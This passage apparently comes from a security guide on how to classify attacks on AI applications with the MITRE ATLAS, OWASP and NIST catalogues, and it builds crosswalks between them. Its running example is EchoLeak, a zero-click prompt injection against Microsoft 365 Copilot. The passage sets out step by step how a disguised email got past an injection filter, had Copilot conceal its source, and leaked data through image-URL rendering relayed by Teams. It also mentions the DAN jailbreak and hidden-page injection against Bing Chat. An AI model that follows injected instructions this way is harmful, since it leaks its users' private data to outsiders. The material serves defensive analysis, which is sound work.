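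The candidates came largely from the threat list, for which OWASP drew on work by NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, academics and vendors. The team then published an early draft. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report hundreds of contributors, thousands of comments and reviews by national cybersecurity agencies. A board of invited experts also gave feedback, and included people from Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Cisco, Oracle and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI.

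The launch post doesn't mention voting or scoring, or explain why Agent Goal Hijack is first and Rogue Agents last. OWASP has described the basis for the LLM numbers, so there is less reason to read the ASI numbers as a measure of importance than the LLM ones.

The agentic list uses incidents as examples and doesn't tally them. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that they designed the entries to respond to real cases and that the risks "are not theoretical", but the post names a case for only six of the ten. One of those six cases is EchoLeak, a researcher's test with no known victims. The other four risks may still be real; privilege abuse, for example, is a familiar problem in ordinary computing. But inclusion in the list is weak evidence that attackers already use a method, and ATLAS's maturity labels, despite their faults, are more informative about that.

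Some of the same people also contributed to several catalogues. OWASP's review board included Apostol Vassilev, first author of the NIST taxonomy, and Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, which worked with MITRE on ATLAS's agent techniques. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) lists among his own roles work with NIST's AI safety consortium and on guidance for the British government's AI security code. The overlap probably helps the catalogues use words consistently. It also means that a risk's appearance in ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and an OWASP list doesn't amount to three independent confirmations.

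### Votes and incidents in the 2026 LLM list

For the 2026 LLM list, OWASP kept the community vote of earlier editions and for the first time checked it against a large set of incident records. In a press release of 2 September, OWASP (2026) says only that there were "thousands" of records. According to Invicti, which quotes and summarises the list itself, the team took 7,714 records of incidents involving language models from public vulnerability databases and found enough detail in 6,639 of them (86%) to classify them. The vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incident data for one quarter.

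ReversingLabs, another security company, reports the same weights and the project leaders' reasons for them. The leaders see the list as a product of consensus and didn't want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgement. They thought a weight of a quarter for the data was enough to move an entry by a tier where the data and practitioners' beliefs were far apart. Only Invicti gives the exact sample size, however, and it makes mistakes. For example, it calls Excessive Agency's rise of three places the biggest on the list, though Unbounded Consumption rose four.

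The resulting order is Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure, Excessive Agency, Supply Chain, Data and Model Poisoning, Unbounded Consumption, Misinformation, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (faults in the index that RAG software searches for documents), and Improper Output Handling.

The rankings from the vote and the incident data differed most for two of these risks. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incident data alone. Misinformation, meaning false or unsupported output that looks credible enough to act on, ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, and finished seventh overall.

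Even a 25% weight on incident data can change the order of the list. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the two rankings, with a weight of 0.75 on the vote and 0.25 on incidents. A risk that came ninth in the vote and second on incidents would score 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25, which is about where Misinformation ended up. A risk that came first in the vote and eleventh on incidents would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, behind a risk that came second on both and scored 2. Invicti describes Sensitive Information Disclosure as the only entry on which vote and data fully agree. If that means it came second on both, a simple average would have put it first and prompt injection lower.

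OWASP must then have done something else. It may have combined scores instead of ranks, so that a large enough lead in the vote outweighed prompt injection's low position in the incident data. The project leaders told ReversingLabs that the balance of weights determines every final ranking, which suggests this explanation. Or the team may have made an allowance for prompt injection. That is closer to the account from Invicti, which says prompt injection stayed first mainly because of what OWASP calls a "defense effect". In either case, it is wrong to cite prompt injection's first place as a finding from incident data, because that data counted against it.

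### What the votes and the incident counts miss

The defence effect is the hypothesis that few successful prompt injection attacks reach the public databases because security teams know the technique well and work hard to stop it. This is reasonable, but the same explanation could be given for any low count. To test it, OWASP would need to know how many attempts defenders had blocked, or how similar applications fare with and without defences, and vulnerability records are a poor source for either. Invicti concludes that low incident counts mean the defences are working, which goes further than the evidence allows.

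The count could also be low because of how people classified the records. EchoLeak, for example, began with prompt injection and ended in a data leak. If the classifiers gave each record only one category, they could have put a case like this under Sensitive Information Disclosure. Some of the gap between the vote and the data would then come from classification rather than a difference in risk.

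An "incident" in this sample may not be an attack, because a vulnerability database mainly lists flaws in products, whether or not anyone has exploited them. An attack on an assistant that a company built for its own staff may also never get a public record. The sample is therefore better evidence of flaws in products that many people use and researchers examine than of harm. Misinformation's place near the top is also odd, since a wrong answer doesn't usually get a CVE number. Infosecurity Magazine confirms that OWASP counts it among the leading threats by incidents, so Invicti didn't misread the result, but the ranking may depend heavily on how the team sorted the records.

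A vote can include information missing from the databases. Practitioners know of attacks their clients never disclosed and defences that are expensive to maintain. They can also judge methods too new to have many records, such as instructions hidden in images or audio. Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that belief and evidence can differ because they measure different things.

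Practitioners vote on the problems they meet and remember, and those who volunteer for a security project aren't a random sample. The "30,000 members" in the headline of OWASP's press release are members on LinkedIn, so the figure doesn't show how many people voted. Voters may have ranked Misinformation low because their judgement hasn't caught up with how models are now used. Invicti points out that the 2025 edition treated it mostly as users trusting a fluent chatbot too much, while a model's output now often triggers the next action without anyone reading it. In its example, a coding assistant files an urgent report about a security flaw it made up, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw.

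OWASP responds to these criticisms by keeping both kinds of evidence and discussing where they differ. In a passage that Invicti quotes, OWASP says that "those disagreements taught us more than the agreements did". That seems right, and it affects how to use the list. For example, a company whose software acts on model output without review has good reason to treat Misinformation as more pressing than its seventh place suggests.

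The case for Excessive Agency is simpler. In OWASP's press release, Bargury calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the record agree most clearly. Invicti says the same in one part of its guide, but in another it names Sensitive Information Disclosure instead. A security team can justify prioritising either of these to a sceptical manager more easily than it can justify prioritising the top-ranked risk.

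## Assigning identifiers to one attack, step by step

A mapper has to match the catalogues' definitions to what happened in a particular attack. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, publishes a guide to doing this with ATT&CK, *Best Practices for MITRE ATT&CK Mapping*, whose second edition dates from early 2023. Limmer's *Helping Cyber Defenders “Decide” to Use MITRE ATT&CK* describes a companion tool, Decider, which asks analysts questions about the attacker's activity until their answers lead to a tactic, technique or sub-technique. According to MITRE (2023), a federal research centre that it runs built Decider with help from the ATT&CK team.

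The second edition and the tool are both older than the ATLAS entries for prompt injection, but their order of work still suits ATLAS. For an attack on an AI application, the mapper also has to add an OWASP category and keep a fuller record of the reasons for each choice. That gives five steps:

1. Write the attack as a sequence of observed actions.
2. Name the attacker's purpose at each action.
3. Choose the technique whose definition fits the action, and a sub-technique only if the evidence supports it.
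4. Add the OWASP category for the failure in the application.
5. Record the evidence, the confidence, the catalogue releases and the rejected alternatives.

EchoLeak is a convenient case to practise on because Microsoft has fixed the flaw, the public accounts are detailed, and several organisations have published mappings to compare.

### Actions and purposes

An action is something a person or software did, according to a source. It helps to describe each action in a plain sentence without catalogue terms, because a mapper who writes "exfiltration" in the first step has chosen a tactic before looking at the evidence.

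Which identifiers a mapper can assign depends on how much detail the source gives. GCVE's copy of the CVE record for EchoLeak has a one-sentence description: command injection in Copilot lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. It doesn't mention an email, a retrieved document or an image. From that sentence alone, a mapper could justify AML.T0051 but not a sub-technique, and couldn't say how the data got out.

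Ravia (2025) calls the method "LLM Scope Violation" in the discoverers' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The phrase describes the attack well but isn't a catalogue entry, so a mapper has to break it down into actions. Ravia also reports that Aim sent Microsoft several attack chains, so the name "EchoLeak" doesn't fully specify what happened. Reddy and Gujral describe one version in which the data leaves only if the employee clicks a link, and a zero-click version in which it leaves as soon as Copilot's answer appears. The two versions need different codes for their last action.

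The zero-click version has six actions:

1. The attacker writes an email with instructions that read like a normal request to the recipient, so Microsoft's prompt injection filter doesn't flag it.
2. The attacker sends the email to an employee.
3. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material and follows the attacker's instructions.
4. Copilot picks out sensitive details from the material it has.
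5. Copilot leaves the email out of its answer, as the attacker instructed.
6. The answer includes an image address containing the sensitive details. The employee's software loads the image automatically, and a trusted Microsoft Teams service passes the request on to the attacker's server.

The attacker's purpose at each step, which ATLAS calls a tactic, is fairly clear. Writing the email is preparation, which ATLAS calls Resource Development. Sending it is Initial Access, and having Copilot follow the instructions is Execution. Copilot then gathers data (Collection), hides where the instructions came from (Defense Evasion) and sends the data out (Exfiltration). The employee's question has no tactic because the employee isn't the attacker.

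Reddy and Gujral also call the attack a new form of privilege escalation, since an outsider obtained data that only insiders should see. ATLAS defines that tactic as trying to gain higher-level permissions, but Copilot used the permissions it already had on the employee's behalf, and the attacker never held any. The Collection tactic covers the same event and requires no change in permissions, so it is the safer choice.

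### Testing techniques against their definitions

To test a candidate technique, the mapper splits MITRE's definition into its parts and looks for evidence of each.

The email's arrival fits AML.T0093, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application. The definition requires that the attacker put malicious prompts into the victim's system through a public-facing application and intend an AI to take them in later. MITRE names email as one such application. Reddy and Gujral supply evidence for both requirements, since their attacker can send mail to the organisation but can't query Copilot. No account shows the attacker using the email to keep a foothold, so only Initial Access, one of the technique's two tactics, belongs in the record.

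Two other entries come close. Phishing, AML.T0052, doesn't fit even though the attack starts with an email, because phishing is social engineering and this attack worked without the employee believing or doing anything the email said. RAG Poisoning, AML.T0070, means placing malicious content in data that a retrieval system indexes. The security company Zenity reports in its own mapping of EchoLeak that Copilot indexed the email, so this definition fits. However, MITRE already includes indexing by a retrieval system among the ways AML.T0093 can work, so using both codes would count one act twice. A team responsible for the index might still want to include AML.T0070.

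Copilot's response to the email fits AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection, because the instructions arrived in data that the model reads during normal work. The attacker couldn't type anything into Copilot, which rules out the direct form.

The Triggered form, AML.T0051.002, is harder to rule out, because the employee's question did set off the attack. But models often read injected text because a user asked for something, so if any question counted as a trigger, Triggered would apply to most indirect injections and be of little use to readers. MITRE's entry links the technique to attackers who have found out what activates an agent, such as an incoming message that starts a workflow. Nobody reports that kind of trigger here. However, Zenity Labs says the email first targeted questions about earnings reports and later a wider range. This is some evidence for Triggered, so the record should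 list it as a rejected alternative.

AML.T0085 (Data from AI Services) covers attackers who use their access to an organisation's AI services to collect sensitive information. Its two sub-techniques cover prompting the service to retrieve data from a RAG database and prompting it to use an agent's tools. The sources don't establish either. According to Aim, the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and files fetched from Microsoft's systems. Zenity Labs describes the employee's question as retrieving both the company data and the email, whereas Reddy and Gujral write in places as if the attacker's instructions caused the retrieval. A mapper can't tell which happened, so the evidence supports only the parent code.

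AML.T0077, LLM Response Rendering, fits the last action almost exactly. MITRE describes a model's answer that contains private information, often in an image address. The user's software sends that information to the attacker when it displays the answer, without the user clicking anything. AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, would require a tool that can write or send, and Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot couldn't send email on its own. AML.T0057, LLM Data Leakage, also applies because it covers any prompt that makes a model leak sensitive information, but AML.T0085 and AML.T0077 together describe the same leak in more detail.

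The relay through Teams has no identifier of its own in the record. AML.T0107, Exploitation for Defense Evasion, covers using a software flaw to get past a security feature, but MITRE describes exploitation as a way to run the attacker's code, and the Teams service only fetched an address. Mentioning the relay as part of the evidence for AML.T0077 is better than stretching another definition to fit it.

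Writing the email fits AML.T0065, LLM Prompt Crafting, which covers using knowledge of a system to write prompts that bypass its defences. Whether AML.T0068, LLM Prompt Obfuscation, also applies depends on the source. Trend Micro's *Preventing Zero-Click AI Threats* describes the attack as relying on invisible text, such as white letters on a white background, which MITRE lists under AML.T0068. Reddy and Gujral describe readable text disguised as business correspondence, and when they call the instructions "hidden", they seem to mean that the purpose was hidden. Their account is much more detailed and follows Aim's disclosure closely, so this mapping omits AML.T0068.

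The instruction to leave out the email fits AML.T0067, LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation, in which an attacker alters parts of an answer so that the user trusts it. Its sub-technique, Citations, covers citations that are wrong, are invented or point to the attacker's data. MITRE doesn't list missing citations, so the mapper should assign only the parent technique, with medium confidence.

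### Prompt injection or jailbreak

AML.T0051 and AML.T0054 are hard to tell apart because MITRE defines the first mainly by the means (malicious input) and the second mainly by the result (output that the model should withhold).

A mapper who finds a logged message that tries to supersede earlier constraints could use MITRE's own text to justify either the jailbreak code or the prompt injection code. MITRE lists such phrasing, which it calls "instruction override", as a jailbreak strategy. But it also says that prompt injections often make a model ignore its original instructions.

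For some other techniques, MITRE explains where one ends and the next begins. Its entry for AML.T0099, which covers poisoned data that an agent reads through a tool, explains when AML.T0093 may also apply and when to consider a different code. The entries for prompt injection and jailbreak have no such note, so a team has to adopt its own rule. Two separate questions work reasonably well:

- Did the attacker's text reach the model as input and make it act in a way that the application or its user didn't intend? If so, add AML.T0051, with the sub-technique for how the text arrived.
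- Did the model produce something that it is meant to withhold even from a legitimate user who asks for it plainly? If so, add AML.T0054.

If both answers are yes, the action gets both codes. If someone removed the model's refusals by altering its weights, only AML.T0054 applies. The best evidence of a jailbreak is a record of the model refusing the same request when asked openly. A published policy that forbids the output is weaker evidence but still useful.

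DAN is a role-play prompt that users typed into ChatGPT, and Reddy and Gujral say that it got past the content filters. Those filters were meant to withhold material from ordinary users, so AML.T0054 applies. AML.T0051.000 also applies because MITRE's definition of direct injection covers this kind of misuse. Some teams may prefer to use AML.T0054 alone and keep prompt injection for text that overrides someone else's instructions. This distinction is cleaner but departs from MITRE's definition, so teams that use it should say so in the record.

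The other case is Bing Chat, where instructions hidden in a web page's code led Microsoft's chatbot to try to phish its own users. This is AML.T0051.001. Reddy and Gujral say that the instructions overrode the system's rules, but they don't say whether the chatbot would have refused a user who asked for the same message. It may well have refused, since developers commonly try to block phishing. Without evidence of a refusal, AML.T0054 belongs among the alternatives. AML.T0068 applies here, unlike in EchoLeak, because MITRE's definition of it includes hidden page elements.

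For EchoLeak, the answer to the first question is clearly yes. On the second, an employee could have asked Copilot for the same internal details and received them, so Copilot wasn't meant to withhold them. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, likewise describes the attack as an extended variant of prompt injection attacks already seen in a dozen products.

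Zenity Labs disagrees and codes EchoLeak as both prompt injection (AML.T0051) and jailbreak (AML.T0054), because the email circumvented Copilot's system instructions and supplied new ones. But most successful injections do something similar, so by this reasoning AML.T0054 would accompany AML.T0051 nearly every time and add little information. Zenity's matrix also defines a jailbreak more narrowly than ATLAS now does, as putting the model into a state where it responds freely to any input, and nobody reports Copilot entering such a state.

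A better argument for the jailbreak code, AML.T0054, is that the attack bypassed a link filter, which is arguably a guardrail, and MITRE's definition includes guardrails. Microsoft's filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed the form of link used in the attack. But the filter was meant to close a route out of the system, which AML.T0077 already covers, and the attack didn't have to overcome any refusal by the model. Leaving out AML.T0054 seems right on balance, but another mapper could reasonably include it.

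### Adding the OWASP categories

An OWASP code should identify the flaw in the application, and one way to find that flaw is to look at what the developer would have to fix. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside content from trusted content in the prompt, which points to Prompt Injection, LLM01:2026. They also recommend stronger output filtering and tighter limits on what the user's software may load, which points to Improper Output Handling, LLM10:2026. Confidence in LLM10 is only medium because Microsoft did check Copilot's output, though not thoroughly enough.

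Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02:2026) also fits because internal data reached an outsider. It shouldn't be the only category, because it describes the harm but gives little help in fixing the problem.

Reddy and Gujral assign Excessive Agency to the step in which Copilot retrieves the email. They argue that letting outside content into an internal context gave Copilot more than it needed. That is a fair criticism of the design, but Copilot is meant to read mail, and it took no action beyond answering. The record can list Excessive Agency as an alternative.

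Copying their codes into a new record would cause errors because they used the 2023 edition. Their LLM02 is Insecure Output Handling, while LLM02:2026 is Sensitive Information Disclosure. Both fit EchoLeak, so a reviewer probably wouldn't notice the change of meaning. Their LLM08 is Excessive Agency, while LLM08:2026 is Hidden Context Exposure, which also sounds plausible for a data leak. Only LLM06 would look wrong, because LLM06:2026 is Unbounded Consumption.

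On the agentic list, ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack) fits because the email turned Copilot from answering the employee to serving the attacker. ASI02 (Tool Misuse) requires evidence that the agent misused a tool, but the accounts only show Copilot retrieving documents as usual and writing an answer.

### The finished record

Every row of the record covers the same event, a researcher's test of the zero-click version of EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711. The mapping uses ATLAS 2026.07, the 2026 OWASP list for language model applications and the December 2025 agentic list. The main evidence is Reddy and Gujral's case study, with Zenity Labs and Aim as supporting sources. "High" confidence means the sources describe every part of the code's definition, and "medium" means one part depends on the mapper's interpretation. Codes with less support go in the last column.

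| Observed action | Purpose | ATLAS technique | OWASP category | Confidence | Rejected alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes an email that the injection filter doesn't flag | Resource Development (AML.TA0003) | AML.T0065, LLM Prompt Crafting | none | High | AML.T0068: the detailed account describes readable text |
| Attacker sends it to an employee | Initial Access (AML.TA0004) | AML.T0093, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | none | High | AML.T0052: no deception of the employee; AML.T0070: same act |
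| Copilot retrieves the email and follows its instructions | Execution (AML.TA0005) | AML.T0051.001, LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | LLM01:2026, ASI01 | High | AML.T0051.002: no specific trigger; AML.T0054: no withheld content; Excessive Agency (LLM03:2026): normal function |
| Copilot picks out sensitive details | Collection (AML.TA0009) | AML.T0085, Data from AI Services | none | High | AML.T0085.000 and .001: sources differ on what caused the retrieval; ASI02: no misused tool |
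| Copilot leaves the email out of its answer | Defense Evasion (AML.TA0007) | AML.T0067, LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation | none | Medium | AML.T0067.000: omission not listed |
| The employee's software loads an image and sends the data out through Teams | Exfiltration (AML.TA0010) | AML.T0077, LLM Response Rendering | LLM02:2026, LLM10:2026 | High; medium for LLM10 | AML.T0086: no sending tool; AML.T0057: less specific; AML.T0107: no attacker code |

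The last column takes the most work, and people often omit it. It lets a reviewer see whether the mapper considered a code and rejected it or never thought of it. It also makes later corrections quicker. If Microsoft published logs showing that the attacker's instructions made Copilot search a particular database, someone could change AML.T0085 to AML.T0085.000 without rechecking the other rows.

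### How the record compares with published mappings

The closest comparison is Zenity Labs' list of seven techniques from its own AI Agents Attack Matrix. Many of the names also appear in ATLAS. Both mappings include indirect prompt injection and automatic image loading. Zenity's general description of Image Rendering appears almost word for word in MITRE's entry for AML.T0077, so the agreement on that technique isn't independent.

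Some differences come from timing. Zenity wrote its post before the Black Hat conference of August 2025, and MITRE's file dates AML.T0085 and AML.T0093 to that autumn. Zenity's mapping therefore has no code for data collection and uses RAG Poisoning for the email's arrival. Other differences come from scope. Zenity includes Acquire Infrastructure because the researchers set up a server on Microsoft's cloud to receive the data. That addition makes sense for analysts who track attackers' servers. Zenity also codes the use of Teams as Abuse Trusted Sites, which records the relay more precisely than the ATLAS mapping does.

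Zenity's choice of Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) is less certain. ATLAS describes this as content that the attacker designs for retrieval to influence a user. The attacker did design the email for retrieval, but wanted to influence Copilot and keep the employee unaware. AML.T0065 fits that aim better.

The record and the post by Sotiropoulos and colleagues both include ASI01. The post was illustrating a category, so the absence of other codes doesn't mean that OWASP considered and rejected them.

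### Common errors

A mapper can easily code the outcome of EchoLeak instead of the method, because Microsoft titled the CVE record an "Information Disclosure Vulnerability". The mapper might stop at LLM02:2026 and AML.T0057 without recording how the attacker got in. To check for this mistake, the mapper can imagine that the same data had leaked in another way, such as through a prompt the attacker typed. If none of the mapper's codes would change, they describe the outcome and not the method.

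Codes chosen by title often look reasonable in a list even when their definitions don't fit the attack. AML.T0108 is called "AI Agent", so someone mapping an attack on an agent could easily select it. MITRE defines it as using an agent on the victim's system as a command-and-control channel, which didn't happen in EchoLeak. A reviewer can catch this error by asking for evidence of each part of the definition.

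The page on EchoLeak from the cloud security vendor Aviatrix is an example of mapping steps that nobody observed. It lists memory poisoning among the techniques, and its account of the attack includes lateral movement and command-and-control channels. None of these appears in Reddy and Gujral's chain. Aviatrix also describes the flaw as exploited in the wild, although CISA's assessment in the CVE record, dated 14 June 2025, lists exploitation as "none". A sequence with an entry under almost every tactic is a common sign of this error, because real accounts usually have gaps.

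Aviatrix also lists User Execution: Malicious Link, which requires the victim to click, for an attack it calls zero-click. The code would fit the earlier version of EchoLeak, in which the employee had to click. Someone may have combined accounts of the two versions, which is another reason to write out the actions before choosing codes.

Mappers usually force an attack into a single code because their form or database has only one field for it. Two mappers may then argue over whether EchoLeak is AML.T0051.001 or AML.T0077, though each code correctly describes a different action in the attack. The choice also affects the defence, because a team that sees only AML.T0051.001 may improve its injection filter and never check whether its software loads images from outside addresses. If the form can't be changed, the mapper should enter the code most useful to readers and attach the full record.

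## Translating identifiers between catalogues

A team that records attacks in ATLAS codes may have a customer who wants OWASP codes. The obvious shortcut is a crosswalk, a table that relates the entries of one catalogue to those of another. But an entry in one catalogue seldom has an exact counterpart in another, because catalogues divide attacks by different properties. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, has an entry for each of the following:

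| Property | Entry for EchoLeak | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's purpose at one step | AML.TA0010, Exfiltration | ATLAS |
| How the text reached the model | AML.T0051.001, LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | ATLAS |
| How the attacker worded the text | F1, Instruction Manipulation, and F4, Social Engineering | PIAtlas |
| The consequence | LLM02:2026, Sensitive Information Disclosure | OWASP |
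| The failure in the application | LLM10:2026, Improper Output Handling | OWASP |

None of these entries can be inferred from the others, because an email can contain any text and different faults in an application can cause the same leak.

### Forty-four schemes on one axis

PIAtlas, the catalogue in the third row, is a taxonomy of prompt injection from *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026). It classifies attacks only by their construction, meaning how the attacker builds the injected text to make a model comply. It leaves out how the text reaches the model (delivery), what the attacker wants (the goal) and how the attacker found a text that works (the search method). An attacker can change all three and keep the same construction.

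PIAtlas has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. The classes come from a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction, in which the model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within a situation and chooses the form of its answer. Each class covers one part of the text that an attacker can alter to influence one of these decisions.

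Damianakis and Psounis then used the six classes to compare other schemes. They collected 44 taxonomies, standards and sets of labels published between 2022 and September 2026, copied their 1,488 categories word for word, and tried to match each one to the classes. They matched 779 categories (52%) to at least one class. The other 709 describe something else, such as delivery or the attacker's goal.

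Most of the ATLAS entries examined for PIAtlas, which were techniques in release 2026.08 involving language models, retrieval and agents, are in the second group. Only three of these techniques describe construction by themselves: AML.T0094 (Delay Execution of LLM Instructions), AML.T0071 (False RAG Entry Injection) and AML.T0068 (LLM Prompt Obfuscation). AML.T0051, the ATLAS entry for prompt injection, is outside PIAtlas, which treats its direct, indirect and triggered forms as differences in delivery. AML.T0053 and AML.T0056 are also outside because they describe what the attacker achieves, a tool call and a stolen system prompt respectively.

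The jailbreak technique, AML.T0054, is also outside the six classes because it names a goal. But the jailbreaking strategies in MITRE's description belong to at least five of them. Overriding instructions is F1, encoding is F3, gradual escalation over several turns is F4, role-play is F5 and a constrained output format is F6. A crosswalk that translated AML.T0054 as F5 would be correct only for role-play.

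OWASP's entry for prompt injection, LLM01:2026, fits only slightly better. It describes an injection by where it enters, how it spreads and how the attacker encoded it, and only the encoding concerns how the attack text is built. Damianakis and Psounis didn't place the agentic lists because the T and ASI codes classify risks in applications rather than attack text.

None of the 1,488 categories required a seventh class, which Damianakis and Psounis offer as evidence, though not proof, that six are enough. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because any injected text that meets no other test goes into F1, and a category that fits none of the six classes can be left out of the taxonomy. The taxonomy's boundary also depends on fine distinctions. Invisible Unicode characters count as obfuscation, but white text on a white background counts as delivery. MITRE puts both under AML.T0068, so that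 technique is only partly inside PIAtlas.

### One ATLAS code, several kinds of attack text

Damianakis and Psounis also classified 13 disclosed incidents. EchoLeak's email contained routine-sounding instructions addressed to a human reader (F1) and a request, justified as compliance, not to mention the email (F4). An attack on Slack's AI assistant combined an instruction phrased as a plain rule (F1) with a fake error message (F2). An attack on GitHub Copilot used only a plain instruction in a source-code comment (F1). In all three, the text reached the model through data it read, so they all fit AML.T0051.001, and a crosswalk starting from that code could not recover the differences between them.

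The same is true of test suites. Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and labelled 8,663 reusable templates from it. Of these, 4,663 came from 13 benchmarks and the other 4,000 came from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. A template can belong to several classes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

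| Class | What the attacker alters | Benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, Instruction Manipulation | The instruction itself | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| F2, Structural Spoofing | The apparent source of the text | 35.3% | 75.6% |
| F3, Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | 5.4% | 68.7% |
| F4, Social Engineering | The reason to comply | 29.5% | 66.6% |
| F5, Scenario Framing | The role or situation | 13.6% | 4.3% |
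| F6, Output Coercion | The form of the answer | 8.4% | 11.8% |

The first row is little evidence about attackers, because even a bare command counts as F1. The second and third rows show that people facing a live defence disguised the source of their text about twice as often as benchmark authors did, and obfuscated it far more often. The AgentDojo benchmark and the competition both test indirect injection, so AML.T0051.001 fits both. But only 8% of AgentDojo's templates use obfuscation, and none use F5 or F6. A defence could therefore do well on AgentDojo and badly against the competition's attacks, and a reader given only the ATLAS code would not see why.

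Structural spoofing is also easy to lose when translating between catalogues, because only eight of the 29 schemes in the main comparison have a category for it. ATLAS has one, but the NIST taxonomy and LLM01:2026 do not.

These percentages depend on labels from a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model labelled one template at a time, choosing from the fixed list of 34 techniques and quoting the words that supported each choice. The first author then labelled 300 records without seeing the model's answers or the source of each record. Damianakis and Psounis compared the two sets of labels using a score that penalises missing and surplus labels, where 1 is a perfect match. The model scored 0.97 on classes and 0.92 on techniques. But the full set of techniques matched on only 56% of records, so the figures for classes are more reliable than those for any single technique.

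Correcting for the disagreements lowers the competition figures to 63.2% for obfuscation and 59.3% for social engineering, but the contrast with the benchmarks remains. The competition sample comes from one contest and over-represents submissions that triggered the assistant's email function.

The reported checks cover the labels on attack texts but not the placement of the 1,488 categories, which is what someone translating identifiers would use. Damianakis and Psounis made those placements themselves and published each one, many with a short note, so others can check them.

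### Five relations

When two entries aren't exact counterparts, a crosswalk should state how they relate. NIST sets out a scheme for this in its report IR 8477. Five relations cover every case, if each code stands for the set of attacks that fall under it:

- **Equal**: every attack under one code also falls under the other.
- **Narrower**: every attack under the first code falls under the second, but some attacks under the second don't fall under the first.
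- **Broader**: the same relation in the other direction.
- **Overlapping**: some attacks fall under both codes, and each code also has attacks that the other lacks.
- **None**: no attack falls under both.

The relations need different amounts of evidence. Three attacks are enough to prove an overlap if one falls under both codes, one under only the first and one under only the second. "Equal", "narrower" and "none" are claims about every possible attack, so they need an argument from the definitions, and one counterexample disproves them. Finding a few attacks under both codes rules out only "none".

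A blank cell could mean that the mapper compared two entries and found nothing in common, or that nobody compared them. Writing "none" or "not examined" in the cell shows which is the case.

Two codes labelled "equal" may still not be interchangeable. Kiribuchi and colleagues say that NISTAML.015 (Indirect Prompt Injection) and NISTAML.027 (Misaligned Outputs) describe identical attacks in terms of different objectives. If they are right, the two codes are equal as sets of attacks, but replacing NISTAML.015 with NISTAML.027 would lose the information that the injected text arrived indirectly.

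### What "maps to" hides

Many crosswalks pair codes without stating how the entries are related. For example, MITRE links AML.T0000 (Search Open Technical Databases) and two of its sub-techniques to the same ATT&CK entry, T1596. A sub-technique is narrower than its parent, and these two cover different sources, so T1596 can be equivalent to at most one of the three.

The definitions suggest that T1596 in ATT&CK isn't equivalent to the ATLAS technique formally linked to it, although the two share a name. The ATLAS technique involves searching public research and technical documentation to learn how an organisation uses AI. T1596 involves looking up technical records on a victim, such as domain registrations, certificates and network scan results. The two overlap only slightly, if at all, so an analyst who followed the link for advice on what to leave out of a company's research papers would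 find advice about something else.

A bare pairing also doesn't show in which direction the translation is valid. Suppose a table pairs AML.T0051.001 (indirect prompt injection) with LLM01:2026 (prompt injection). Every indirect prompt injection is a prompt injection, so translating from ATLAS to OWASP is safe. The reverse translation can be wrong, because an incident marked LLM01 may have involved text that the attacker typed in. A tool that uses the table in both directions will mislabel some direct injections as indirect.

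### A small crosswalk for three techniques

Before comparing codes, a mapper has to decide whether they apply to whole attacks or to single actions. The crosswalk below compares single actions, because most long attacks, taken whole, would produce overlaps between unrelated codes. For example, EchoLeak involved both AML.T0077 (LLM Response Rendering) and ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack), but the two codes describe different moments in the attack.

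The table uses the same catalogue releases as the EchoLeak record. The relations are judgements based on the definitions, not statements by MITRE or OWASP. Each row reads from left to right, so the first row means that AML.T0051.001 is narrower than LLM01:2026.

| ATLAS technique | Relation | OWASP category | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0051.001, LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Narrower than | LLM01:2026, Prompt Injection | LLM01 covers both direct and indirect injection |
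| AML.T0051.001 | Overlaps | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | Both: the EchoLeak email. Only the technique: hidden text that distorts a summary by a model with no tools. Only ASI01: a typed prompt that redirects an agent |
| AML.T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation | Overlaps | LLM03:2026, Excessive Agency | Both: an attacker makes an assistant delete mail when it only needed to read it. Only the technique: an attacker triggers a tool that the agent does need. Only LLM03: an agent with needless permissions deletes data by mistake |
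| AML.T0053 | Overlaps | ASI02, Tool Misuse | Both: an attacker makes an agent wipe files. Only the technique: an attacker makes an agent look up a calendar entry. Only ASI02: an agent misreads a request and wipes the wrong files |
| AML.T0077, LLM Response Rendering | Narrower than | LLM02:2026, Sensitive Information Disclosure | The technique requires private data to reach the attacker; LLM02 also covers leaks that a user simply reads in an answer |
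| AML.T0077 | None | ASI01 to ASI10 | No agentic category concerns how the user's software displays an answer |

Half of the rows are overlaps, for similar reasons. MITRE defines a technique by what an attacker does, while OWASP often defines a category by what goes wrong, which can happen without an attacker. In those cases, neither the technique nor the category can contain the other.

The rows for AML.T0053 are the most open to dispute. ASI02 involves destructive effects, and people may disagree about whether reading a private calendar counts as one. If it does, the mapper needs another example for "only the technique", and the relation might even change to "narrower". Writing the example down gives reviewers something to test, which a bare "AML.T0053 maps to ASI02" does not.

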